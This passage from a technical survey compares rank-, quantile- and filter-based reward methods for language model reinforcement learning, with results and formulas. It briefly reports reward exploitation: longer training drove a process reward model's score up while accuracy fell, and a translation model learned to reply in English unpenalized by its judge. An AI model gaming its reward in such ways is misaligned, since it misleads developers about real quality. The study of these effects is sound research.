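In a third task, the smallest model trained on instruction-following prompts, and a program rather than a judge checked whether its responses obeyed rules such as avoiding commas. GOPO again scored higher at earlier checkpoints.

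### How much comes from larger steps

GOPO changes the size of the advantages as well as their spacing. GRPO's standardized advantages have a mean square of exactly 1. GOPO's are G evenly spaced numbers with a gap of 4/(G − 1), and their mean square is

(gap²) · (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

This factor is 4 for G = 2 and 1.71 for G = 8, and it falls towards 1.33 as the group grows. Choi and colleagues prove that the mean square of the random part of the gradient grows by the same factor, provided that the responses' contributions are uncorrelated and equally variable. If the scores are evenly spaced and G = 8, every GOPO advantage is 1.31 (the square root of 1.71) times the GRPO advantage.

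In that case, GOPO with plain gradient steps is equivalent to GRPO with a 31 percent higher learning rate and a KL penalty about a quarter weaker. Adam-type optimizers, which are common in language model training, cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so with them only the weaker KL penalty would remain. With either kind of optimizer, the model is likely to move further from the reference policy in the same number of steps.

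Choi and colleagues argue that the KL divergence between successive policies grows with the square of the gradient, and they connect GOPO's larger gradients with a steep rise in KL divergence on the summarization task. But they didn't compare GOPO and GRPO at equal KL divergence. They used a KL budget only to decide when to stop training the larger models, based on the GOPO model's divergence. They then compared both methods at the same step.

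Larger steps probably don't explain the whole speed-up. Following the same path 31 percent faster would take 76 percent as many steps, but GOPO needed about 50 percent. The win rates give mixed evidence. If GOPO only moved faster, it should lead early and lose its lead as the other method catches up. This happened with the 4-billion-parameter model on summaries, where GOPO's win rate averaged 56 percent over the first four checkpoints and 50 percent over the last three. With the other two models, GOPO's lead on summaries lasted until the end.

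Multiplying GOPO's advantages by 0.76 would remove the difference in size, so that a test would isolate the effect of the ranks. Converting scores to ranks and then standardizing the ranks would do the same.

### Ranks with advantages of the usual size

Niu and colleagues take the second route with a method called RLRR, short for reinforcement learning with relative rewards. For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward is

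(lowest rank − rank) / (lowest rank − 1)

which is 1 for the best response and 0 for the worst. This reward then goes into GRPO's advantage formula. With the standard division, the mean squared advantage is 1 again, and any gain must come from the ranks.

The paper tests this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two existing reward models on WritingBench, where a separate critic model scores responses to writing tasks. Converting scores to ranks raised the WritingBench result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. These gains are small, and the paper gives no error bars, but they are in the same direction as GOPO's.

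Niu and colleagues trained a ranking reward model that reads four responses together and outputs their order, instead of scoring each one alone. Training with it raised the WritingBench result to 81.3. On this task, improving the order of the responses helped several times as much as keeping an existing order and discarding the gaps between scores.

For mathematics, where a program can check the answer, RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to the reward for correctness:

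reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.1 · tanh(lowest rank/rank − 1)

The bonus provides a training signal from groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. GRPO gets no signal from these groups because their rewards are identical. In one GRPO run, the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40 percent late in training. Niu and colleagues intended the curve to favour the top responses, but it separates middling responses from poor ones more than it separates the best from the second best. In a group of eight, the first two responses receive bonuses of 0.1000 and 0.0995, the fifth receives 0.054 and the last receives nothing.

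Before calculating rewards, Niu and colleagues sort the responses by correctness. They then group correct answers into length bands of 2,048 tokens, rank shorter bands first, and use the ranking model's order only within a band. They also keep the advantage of a correct answer from falling below −0.001, so training barely penalizes a correct answer for ranking below other correct answers.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4 percent with GRPO. Two further experiments suggest that the quality of the ranking contributed little to such gains. In one, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered responses at random. On four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 percent, the random order 37.5 percent and the ranking model 38.0 percent, so about 70 percent of the improvement required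 no judgement of quality beyond correctness. The limit on negative advantages may explain part of this result. When every response in a group is correct, the limit leaves mainly positive advantages, which reinforce correct answers.

The other experiment varied the group size. RLRR led GRPO by 0.4 points with four responses per prompt and by 1.0 with eight, but the two tied at 55.4 percent with sixteen. The responses in a larger group are less likely to all get the same reward, so GRPO wastes fewer groups.

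### Scoring a whole group at once

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed another reward model that reads responses together, this one for machine translation. It writes an analysis comparing all the candidate translations, ranks them, and gives each a score that agrees with the ranking. GRPO then standardizes the scores as usual, so this method keeps the score gaps that GOPO discards.

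Language models that judge each translation alone often give the top score to several translations of clearly different quality, which leaves GRPO with no difference in score to learn from. Yang and colleagues wanted to fix this, and found that judgements were far more accurate when the model read the candidates together. On idioms, slang and technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked an expert's translation over a weaker model's in 51 percent of cases when it scored them separately and in 89 percent when it saw both.

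The paper's 7-billion-parameter model reached 74 percent on this test. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data reached 59 percent, and a model trained to write separate judgements reached 38 percent.

The difference carried over to training. Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train the same translation model, and another language model scored translations from English into seven languages:

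| Reward | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 65.7 |
| Separate written judgements | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry scores | 64.9 |
| Joint ranking and scores | 83.9 |

The model that scored 8.2 had learned to answer in English whatever the target language, a mistake the separate judge did not penalize. The three models trained with reinforcement learning used the same standardized advantage, so the differences between them come from the reward models, not from a rank transform.

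Yang and colleagues point out that when responses are compared only with one another, the best translation in a group still gets a high score even if all of them are poor, and training makes it more likely. GOPO and ordinary GRPO share this problem because both measure a response only against its group.

### Counting wins against samples or anchors

A generative reward model compares two responses by writing out its reasoning and then naming the better one, without producing a score. Developers have usually turned this choice into a number by taking the probability that the model assigns to the winner's label. But after the model has written its reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1 and is a poor measure of how much better one response is.

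In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead make a response's reward proportional to the number of responses it beats. It is compared with either the other responses in its group or fixed "anchor" responses from a reference policy. The anchor version is the estimated quantile reward described earlier, with pairwise verdicts in place of score comparisons. GRPO then standardizes the rewards in both versions.

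Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before it answers, using eight responses and eight anchors per prompt. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Probability of the winner's label | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
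| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0% | 10.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% |

In the rows with eight votes, the reward model judged each pair eight times and the majority decided. The paper's headline improvement on AlpacaEval 2, from 35.8 to 41.3 percent, was measured with this extra computation. Without voting, the score rose to 39.4 percent. The experiment doesn't test ranks for ordinary reward models, because no run converts the scalar model's scores into win counts.

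Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the order that overrides the fewest votes when ranking within the group with eight votes. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with the larger one.

They prefer anchors to comparisons within the group because, they argue, comparing responses with others from the current model gives training a moving target. A response's reward can fall just because the model's other responses have improved. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward in both versions, so with anchors the advantage still depends on the other responses, even though the reward does not. The results are also inconclusive, since anchors did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger reward model and comparisons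 within the group did slightly better with the smaller one.

At the sizes used here, ranking eight responses against eight anchors takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28. Anchors are supposed to save computation for large groups, because the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the group size.

Wang and colleagues also disagree with Choi and colleagues about what a reward should preserve. They argue that the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality, and that win counts achieve this because a much better response beats more competitors. Comparing responses with anchors can achieve this if enough anchors fall between the two responses in quality. But when the eight responses in a group are compared with each other, consistent verdicts without ties always produce the win counts 7, 6, 5 and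 so on down to 0, no matter how much the responses differ in quality. After GRPO's standardization, these counts equal GOPO's evenly spaced ranks divided by 1.31.

### Noisy scores from 1 to 10

Many developers ask a language model to grade each response on a scale such as 1 to 10. These grades often tie and vary from one attempt to the next. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured this variation by having a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, grading every response sixteen times. They calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all sixteen rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.61, well below the 0.9 that they consider reliable enough for stable training. For some responses, the standard deviation of the grades reached about 4.5 points.

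Their method, ODRPO, splits a grade into yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? It standardizes the answers to each question separately across the group and adds the results. A weight for each question favours thresholds that about half the group passes:

weight for threshold k = √k · (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of the group that passes

Patel and colleagues argue that this keeps a mistaken grade from distorting the whole update. Consider a group with grades of 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 10. The mean is 6, so GRPO gives the three 6s an advantage of zero. If the last grade had been 6, they would have received +1. Under ODRPO, passing the threshold of 6 adds the same amount to a response's advantage whether the top grade is 6 or 10, and the three 6s keep a small positive advantage.

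The protection is limited, though, because only the top response passes four further thresholds, and it earns a large amount at each. It accounts for 78 percent of the sum of squared advantages, compared with 80 percent under GRPO, so a mistaken grade of 10 still dominates the update. GOPO would limit the top response's share to 29 percent, but it would have to assign different ranks to responses with the same grade.

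Patel and colleagues trained two Qwen models with this grader and averaged their scores on three benchmarks covering factual accuracy, chat and instruction following. A variant that gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median averaged 48.1 percent on the larger model, compared with 46.9 for GRPO, and 44.9 percent on the smaller model, compared with 44.2. The largest reported gain, 14.8 percent on factual accuracy, is a relative improvement over MaxRL, which divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. On that benchmark, MaxRL scored 14.2 percent, ODRPO 16.3 and plain GRPO 19.0.

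The obvious alternative to ODRPO is to ask the grader several times and take the most common grade. In the MaxRL experiments on chat, ODRPO with one grade per response had a win rate of 57 percent against the untrained model. MaxRL's best win rate was 55 percent, with sixteen grades per response. ODRPO therefore seems useful when grading is expensive, although it doesn't remove the influence of outliers.

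### Correctness first, preference second

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, provide the most direct test of GOPO by another team. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with two kinds of reward. One was a program's verdict on the final answer. The other was the score of a process reward model, which judges the steps of the reasoning. Using each reward with both advantage formulas gave these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

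| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Correct or incorrect | 37.4% | 36.0% |

Using ranks helped slightly with the learned score and hurt slightly with the program's verdict, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The results fit the view that ranks suit learned scores. Ties could explain the worse result with the program's verdict if the software ordered equally correct answers arbitrarily.

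Pronesti and colleagues' own method, G3PO, combines the two rewards. It ranks every correct response ahead of every incorrect one, uses the process score to order responses within each class, and applies GOPO's formula to the resulting ranks. Responses that tie on both rewards share their average rank, so in a group of eight tied responses, every advantage is zero. G3PO averaged 42.1 percent on the same benchmarks, compared with 39.5 percent for the best weighted sum of the two rewards under GRPO, which put a weight of 0.8 on correctness.

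They attribute the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but their own analysis casts doubt on this. They show that if process scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 0.5 on correctness ranks every correct response ahead of every incorrect one. The run with a weight of 0.8 therefore had the same priority, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. The difference must come from the even spacing, from GOPO's larger advantages or from chance. Even spacing gives the process score much more influence among correct answers. In a group with four correct answers, their advantages range from 0.29 to 2 under G3PO, while under the weighted sum they would typically all be near 1.

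This influence can heavily penalize a correct answer, which Niu and colleagues deliberately avoid. If six of eight answers are correct, G3PO gives the lowest-ranked correct answer an advantage of −0.86, and training makes it less likely. RLRR would limit the penalty to −0.001, and GRPO with a plain correctness reward would give the same answer +0.58.

In the training records, G3PO's median gradient was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for GRPO, roughly as its larger advantages would suggest. But GRPO's gradient exceeded twice its median on 7 percent of steps and once reached almost five times the median, while G3PO's never exceeded twice its own. The final KL divergence was 0.016 for G3PO, 0.018 for GRPO and 0.024 for GOPO. Larger rank advantages therefore don't always move a model further from the reference policy, although the comparison is only suggestive because the three runs used different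 rewards.

Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long to see whether the model would exploit the process reward model. With GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4 to 74.8 percent. With G3PO, the process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy fell from 78.1 to 77.6 percent. Responses became about twice as long in both cases. Under G3PO, a wrong answer can never rank above a correct one in the same group, however high its process score, which probably limited the damage. But when all the answers in a group are wrong, the process score alone determines which ones training reinforces.

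## Losses and filters that use only the order of the scores

A developer can also use a reward model's ranking without turning it into a reward or an advantage. One way is to train the language model to imitate the top-ranked responses to each prompt. The other is to train it to give better-ranked responses higher probabilities. Most of these methods date from 2023, and none computes a quantile.

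### Imitating the best responses

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe the simplest filter. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample n responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the text of the kept responses.

The improved model then generates the responses for the next round. RAFT therefore imitates best-of-n sampling from a reference model that is updated each round, much as BOND later did. If every round matched best-of-n sampling exactly, two rounds with n = 8 would match best-of-64 sampling from the original model.

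In practice, RAFT fell well short of that. Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Best-of-8 sampling from the starting model had an average score of 2.48, but the trained model reached only 2.14 after the 15 to 18 rounds it took to converge. Although the two figures come from slightly different sampling settings, the model apparently never matched its first target.

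With n = 32, RAFT raised the average score from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. Human judges preferred RAFT's response on 66 of 100 prompts and PPO's on 14. The result was closer, 44 to 32, against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty. Because of memory limits, Dong and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices with PPO but the whole model with RAFT, so the comparison favours RAFT.

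Meta used the same idea under the name rejection sampling. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta sampled several responses per prompt from its latest 70-billion-parameter model, selected the best with a reward model, and fine-tuned on it. After that, Meta also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. It trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the responses selected from the largest one.

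Repeated filtering caused some forgetting. The third version of Llama 2-Chat trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept using rejection sampling for Llama 3, typically with 10 to 30 responses per prompt.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reuse each batch of samples several times. A "Grow" step samples between 25 and 1,000 translations of each sentence. An "Improve" step fine-tunes on the sampled and human translations that score above a threshold. The developer then raises the threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and eventually to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeats the Improve step on the same data.

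On German-to-English translation, four Improve steps of ReST raised the average reward from 70.9 to 77.8 (out of 100), and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. Human raters preferred every version of ReST they saw to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's.

### Which filters depend on the scale of the scores

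RAFT and Llama 2 select the best response to each prompt, so only the order of the scores within a prompt matters. ReST filters responses by a score threshold, so the values of the scores matter too. Prompts A and B from the first section illustrate the difference, with reference scores of −2.1, −1.9, −1.8, −1.4 and −1.0 for A, and 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 9.0 for B.

| Filter | Kept from A | Kept from B |
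|---|---|---|
| Best two for each prompt | −1.4, −1.0 | 3.3, 9.0 |
| Above the prompt's mean score | −1.4, −1.0 | 9.0 |
| Best four of all ten | None | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 9.0 |
| Above 0 | None | All five |

Keeping the best two responses for each prompt gives the same selection after any increasing rescaling, even one that differs between prompts. Shifting or doubling the scores does not affect filtering by the prompt's mean, but a nonlinear rescaling can change the selection. Ranking all ten responses together is guaranteed to give the same selection only if the same increasing rescaling applies to every prompt. Adding 10 to the scores for prompt A alone would reverse the result, although it would not change any preference the reward model predicts.

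Dong and colleagues describe a version of RAFT that samples one response per prompt and keeps the top-scoring share of the batch. This requires far fewer samples than ranking responses within each prompt, but they preferred the within-prompt version because they thought comparing an ordinary reward model's scores across prompts was meaningless.

An absolute threshold also makes the number of training examples uneven across prompts. If 90 of 100 responses to one prompt pass and only two pass for another, the first prompt supplies 45 times as many examples. Gulcehre and colleagues note that harder sentences may have no examples, so they tried keeping a fixed percentage of the translations of each sentence. The results were generally similar to those with a single threshold, and keeping less than the top 10 percent brought little further gain. Their reward model was trained on human quality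 ratings of translations, which may explain why its scores were comparable enough between sentences for a single threshold to work.

An absolute threshold is the natural choice when a program checks the answers, because a reward of 1 means "correct" on every prompt. Always keeping the best response to each prompt would train the model to imitate a wrong answer whenever all the responses were wrong.

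RAFT can also depend on the scale of the scores if it uses the optional KL penalty that Dong and colleagues offer, which subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each score before ranking. Doubling the scores would then halve the relative influence of the penalty and could change which response ranks first.

In one test with noisy scores, they added noise to the scores for a random fifth of the prompts, including an offset shared by all responses to the same prompt. A shared offset can't change which response to a prompt scores highest. RAFT remained stable, while PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. However, they ran PPO without first centring the rewards, a step they recognize as important for its stability.

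### The win rate and KL divergence of a top fraction

Suppose a developer keeps the top fraction α of reference responses to each prompt and trains a model that reproduces the survivors exactly. Reference quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so the survivors' quantiles are uniform between 1 − α and 1. The win rate is their average:

win rate = ((1 − α) + 1) / 2 = 1 − α/2

Filtering removes every response below the cut-off and multiplies the probability of every survivor by 1/α. The log probability ratio is therefore the same for every response the model produces, and the KL divergence is its average:

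KL = log(1/α)

The formulas match those given earlier for sampling until a response passes a threshold, because both procedures produce the same distribution. Matching the win rate of best-of-n takes α = 2/(n + 1), and the filter always has the higher KL divergence:

| Win rate | Fraction kept | KL of the top fraction | KL of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.193 (n = 2) |
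| 80.0% | 0.400 | 0.916 | 0.636 (n = 4) |
| 88.9% | 0.222 | 1.504 | 1.204 (n = 8) |
| 94.1% | 0.118 | 2.140 | 1.835 (n = 16) |

The gap exists because the filter ignores the order among the responses it keeps, and it approaches 1 − log 2, about 0.31, as n grows. With α = 0.4, a response at quantile 0.61 and one at 0.99 both become 2.5 times as likely. Best-of-4 multiplies the first by 0.91 and the second by 3.9, and favoring higher-ranked responses in this way gives more wins for the same KL divergence. If the reward model can't reliably order good responses, the disadvantage of treating them equally is smaller than these figures.

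Keeping the best of eight responses is a weaker filter than keeping the top eighth of the reference distribution, because the best of eight draws falls outside that top eighth with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34 percent. RAFT with n = 8 therefore has a target win rate of 88.9 percent in its first round, while a filter that keeps the true top eighth has a target of 93.75 percent with a KL divergence of 2.08. Best-of-15 would reach that higher win rate with a KL divergence of 1.77.

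### Losses that train the model to rank

Ranking losses use the lower-ranked responses that filters discard, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to better and worse responses. Below, p_i is the average log probability per token of response i. Averaging keeps long responses from ranking low merely because they contain more tokens.

**RRHF.** Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, compare every pair of responses to a prompt. Their loss is

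(sum of max(0, p_i − p_j) over all pairs where j has the higher score) − log π(best response | x)

The first part of the loss penalizes a pair only if the model gives the worse response a higher p. It is zero when both responses have the same p, so it doesn't require any particular gap. The second part is ordinary supervised training on the winner.

**SLiC-HF.** Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, require a gap. For a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the loss is

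max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ · log π(y_ref | x)

With a margin of δ = 1, the comparison term has no further effect on training once the better response is at least exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as the worse one. The last term is supervised training on a target text y_ref, which is either a human summary or the best sampled one. The pairs come from a knockout tournament among eight sampled summaries, whose seven matches give seven pairs.

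SLiC-HF sets the same margin between log probabilities for every pair, so it uses only the order of the scores. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the margin can instead depend on the difference in score or rank. A margin based on score differences would make the loss depend on the scale of the scores.

**PRO.** Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, train on a whole ranked list. For m responses numbered from best to worst, the ranking part of the loss is

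−Σ log[ exp(p_k) / (exp(p_k) + exp(p_{k+1}) + … + exp(p_m)) ], summed over k = 1, …, m − 1

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) trains the model to pick the best response from the full list, then the second best from the rest, and so on. The loss has the same form as the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. With two responses, it is the Bradley-Terry loss with p in place of the reward score. PRO also includes supervised training on the best response.

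In this form, PRO uses order alone. Song and colleagues also propose a version that multiplies each p_i by the gap between the reward model's scores for responses k and i, so that clearly worse responses are penalized more than slightly worse ones. They report that this helped significantly when training on the ranking part alone, and somewhat with supervised training added. The change also makes the loss depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale, since doubling the scores doubles every multiplier.

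**LiPO.** *LiPO* (2024) gives each response a label ψ between 0 and 1 and treats alignment as a ranking problem of the kind search engines solve. Its lambda loss adds up, over all pairs where ψ_i is larger than ψ_j,

Δ_ij · log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), with s_i = β log(π(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x))

Without the weight Δ_ij, each term would be the DPO loss for that pair. The weight is

Δ_ij = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| · |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

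where τ_i is the response's current position when the model's own values of s are sorted. The first factor brings back the size of the difference between labels. A pair labelled 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 6.4 times the weight of a pair labelled 0.9 and 0.8 in the same positions. The second factor emphasizes the top of the list, where exchanging positions 1 and 2 counts about 21 times as much as exchanging 7 and 8. If the labels are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss again depends only on order. If they are rescaled reward scores, it depends on the gaps as well.

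Two other papers optimize NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from web search that also motivates LiPO's weights. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) makes the sorting step differentiable so that a model can train on NDCG directly. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) reports consistent gains over pairwise and listwise methods. Both papers used a reward model to rank the training responses, so longer lists did not add human judgement. GOPO and RLRR have since applied listwise ranking to reinforcement learning.

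### Early results with ranking losses

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using four sampled responses and two from Anthropic's dataset for each prompt. RRHF and PPO both raised the average reward from −1.18 to −1.03. Human judges preferred RRHF on 27 prompts and PPO on 25, and rated the two equal on 48. The trained model's average reward was close to the average score of the best training response for each prompt, so Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as learning from best-of-n sampling.

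The choice of responses can matter more than the loss. On Anthropic's dialogues, Song and colleagues evaluated 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with a different reward model from the one that had ranked the training responses:

| Method | Two dataset responses | With an Alpaca response added | With a ChatGPT response added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
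| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

PRO led in two of the three columns. But adding one ChatGPT response to each list improved all three methods by 11 to 13 points, far more than the methods differed within any column.

### What training only on winners misses

Supervised training on winners doesn't use the losing responses. It lowers their probability only indirectly, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Given unlimited winners, a sufficiently flexible model would match their distribution exactly and so produce losers as rarely as best-of-n sampling does. But with limited data, raising the probability of a good response can also raise that of a poor one with similar wording.

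Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries per post from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, then either fine-tuned on the best one or applied the ranking loss. Their ranking model judged the results against human-written summaries:

| Training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 24 words |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight | 65.4% | 28 words |
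| SLiC-HF | 86.2% | 38 words |

Part of the gain could come from length, since SLiC-HF's summaries were a third longer. Human raters still chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best of four for 73 of 100 posts, and the fine-tuned model's for 5. They also rated SLiC-HF's higher among summaries of similar length.

RRHF shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In one setting, removing the ranking loss and keeping supervised training on the winner reduced the gain in average reward from 0.15 to 0.04. Gui and colleagues similarly found that supervised training on best-of-8 winners barely improved the reference policy.

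### Filtering against policy gradients since 2025

In these three comparisons, the training responses were sampled once, before training. Filtering does much better when the model keeps generating new ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, sampling four answers per problem in each round. Here RAFT kept only correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks:

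| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ still trains only on correct answers. It corrects for changes in the model since it sampled those answers, and it stops raising a token's probability once the increase exceeds 20 percent. It came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. The paper gives no error bars, so these gaps may be due to chance.

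Filtering is especially well suited to mathematics problems with checkable answers. All correct answers earn the same reward, so the filter loses no information by treating the answers it keeps equally. The results therefore don't show that RAFT would match GRPO on open-ended chat scored by a reward model.

RAFT++, which trains only on winners, improved faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++'s answers had fallen sharply, so the model was exploring fewer ways of solving a problem. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative examples. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer leaves more probability for other answers, including correct solutions that the model rarely tries. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities slowed the loss of entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training.

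Negative examples can also do harm. Plain REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, it made all of them less likely without indicating what to do instead. On hard problems with a pass rate of 10 percent, 66 percent of groups of four contain no correct answer. Removing such groups helped REINFORCE more than any other change. Removing the all-correct groups as well brought average accuracy to 56.4 percent on Qwen and 28.5 percent on Llama, level with GRPO.

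Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores groups in which every answer is wrong, and that normalizing the rewards contributes little. One of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, yet REINFORCE with only that change did not earn higher rewards.

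Later methods combine filtering with reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising beginnings of solutions, then has the model write new continuations and trains it on those with a variant of GRPO, so the model still learns from its failures. This method outperformed plain GRPO on several programming benchmarks. Filtering is also useful after reinforcement learning. According to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025), developers sample from the trained model, keep the good responses and mix them with other data for a further round of supervised training, often on about 800,000 examples in total.

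## What is lost when score magnitudes are discarded

Quantile rewards, group ranks and best-of-n filters all preserve the order of a reward model's scores but discard the distances between them. Those distances could show how much better one response is than another, how much more is at stake on one prompt than another, or whether a response is good enough. How much this loss matters depends on whether the scores contained that information.

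### Gaps within a prompt

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges prefer a response 52.5 percent of the time if it scores 0.1 points higher than the alternative, and 95 percent of the time if it scores 3 points higher. A win rate based on score order counts each as one win. Suppose a new model scores 0.1 points higher than the reference policy in 60 percent of comparisons and 3 points lower in the rest. Its win rate is 60 percent, but if the scores are right, judges would prefer its responses only 33 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.047).

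The quantile reward preserves some information about distance, because the difference between two quantiles is the share of reference responses that score between them. If reference scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving from a score of 0 to 1 raises the quantile by 0.34, while moving from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.001. Score gaps in the tails almost disappear, which is most dangerous at the bottom, where rare but disastrous responses lie.

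Suppose 1 percent of reference responses to a prompt score −50 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Policy A always scores 0.6. Policy B scores 0.8 nine times out of ten and −50 otherwise. If a score's quantile is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher, then scores of 0.6, 0.8 and −50 have quantiles of 0.604, 0.802 and 0.01.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
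|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | −4.28 | A |
| Average quantile | 0.60 | 0.72 | B |
| Average log quantile | −0.50 | −0.66 | A |

B has the higher average quantile because a disastrous score counts as no more than one lost comparison. Replacing −50 with −5,000 or −0.01 would not change the average quantile.

The logarithm agrees with the average score here only because disasters are rare among the reference responses. If the reference policy scored −50 on 10 percent of its responses, the average log quantile would favour B (−0.41 against −0.45), while the average score would still favour A. Among the exponential transforms that Balashankar and colleagues use, −exp(−10u) favours A and exp(10u) favours B. The transform determines how much a disaster counts, but no transform of the quantile can recover how low its score was.

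Policy B can't be the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective. Under any increasing transform, that optimum produces the lowest-ranked responses less often than the reference policy does, so fewer than 1 percent of its responses would be disasters. Policy B can arise only when training can't adjust each response separately. For example, a more confident style might improve most answers and ruin a few. Developers can't rule out such trade-offs because a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses.

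### Differences between prompts

Reference quantiles are uniformly distributed on every prompt, so the optimal policy favors higher-scoring responses equally strongly on every prompt. With β = 0.1, it makes the best response 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, whether the reference responses range from good to slightly better or from dangerous to safe.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of two models compared on three prompts. The first model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second improves spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model has the higher win rate, two prompts out of three, although its improvements total only 0.4 units.

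Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons that record only which response is better. Suppose there are two models, each better than the other on one prompt, and two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers supply identical comparisons, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Training involves such trade-offs between prompts. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the validation examples ended higher than it began.

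The proof also applies to raw reward model scores, since they too come from comparisons. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives both pairs similar score gaps, even though the stakes differ. Converting the scores to quantiles therefore discards less information about stakes than the spread of the scores suggests. It may still discard some, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing the differences in score level between prompts made the responses they selected worse.

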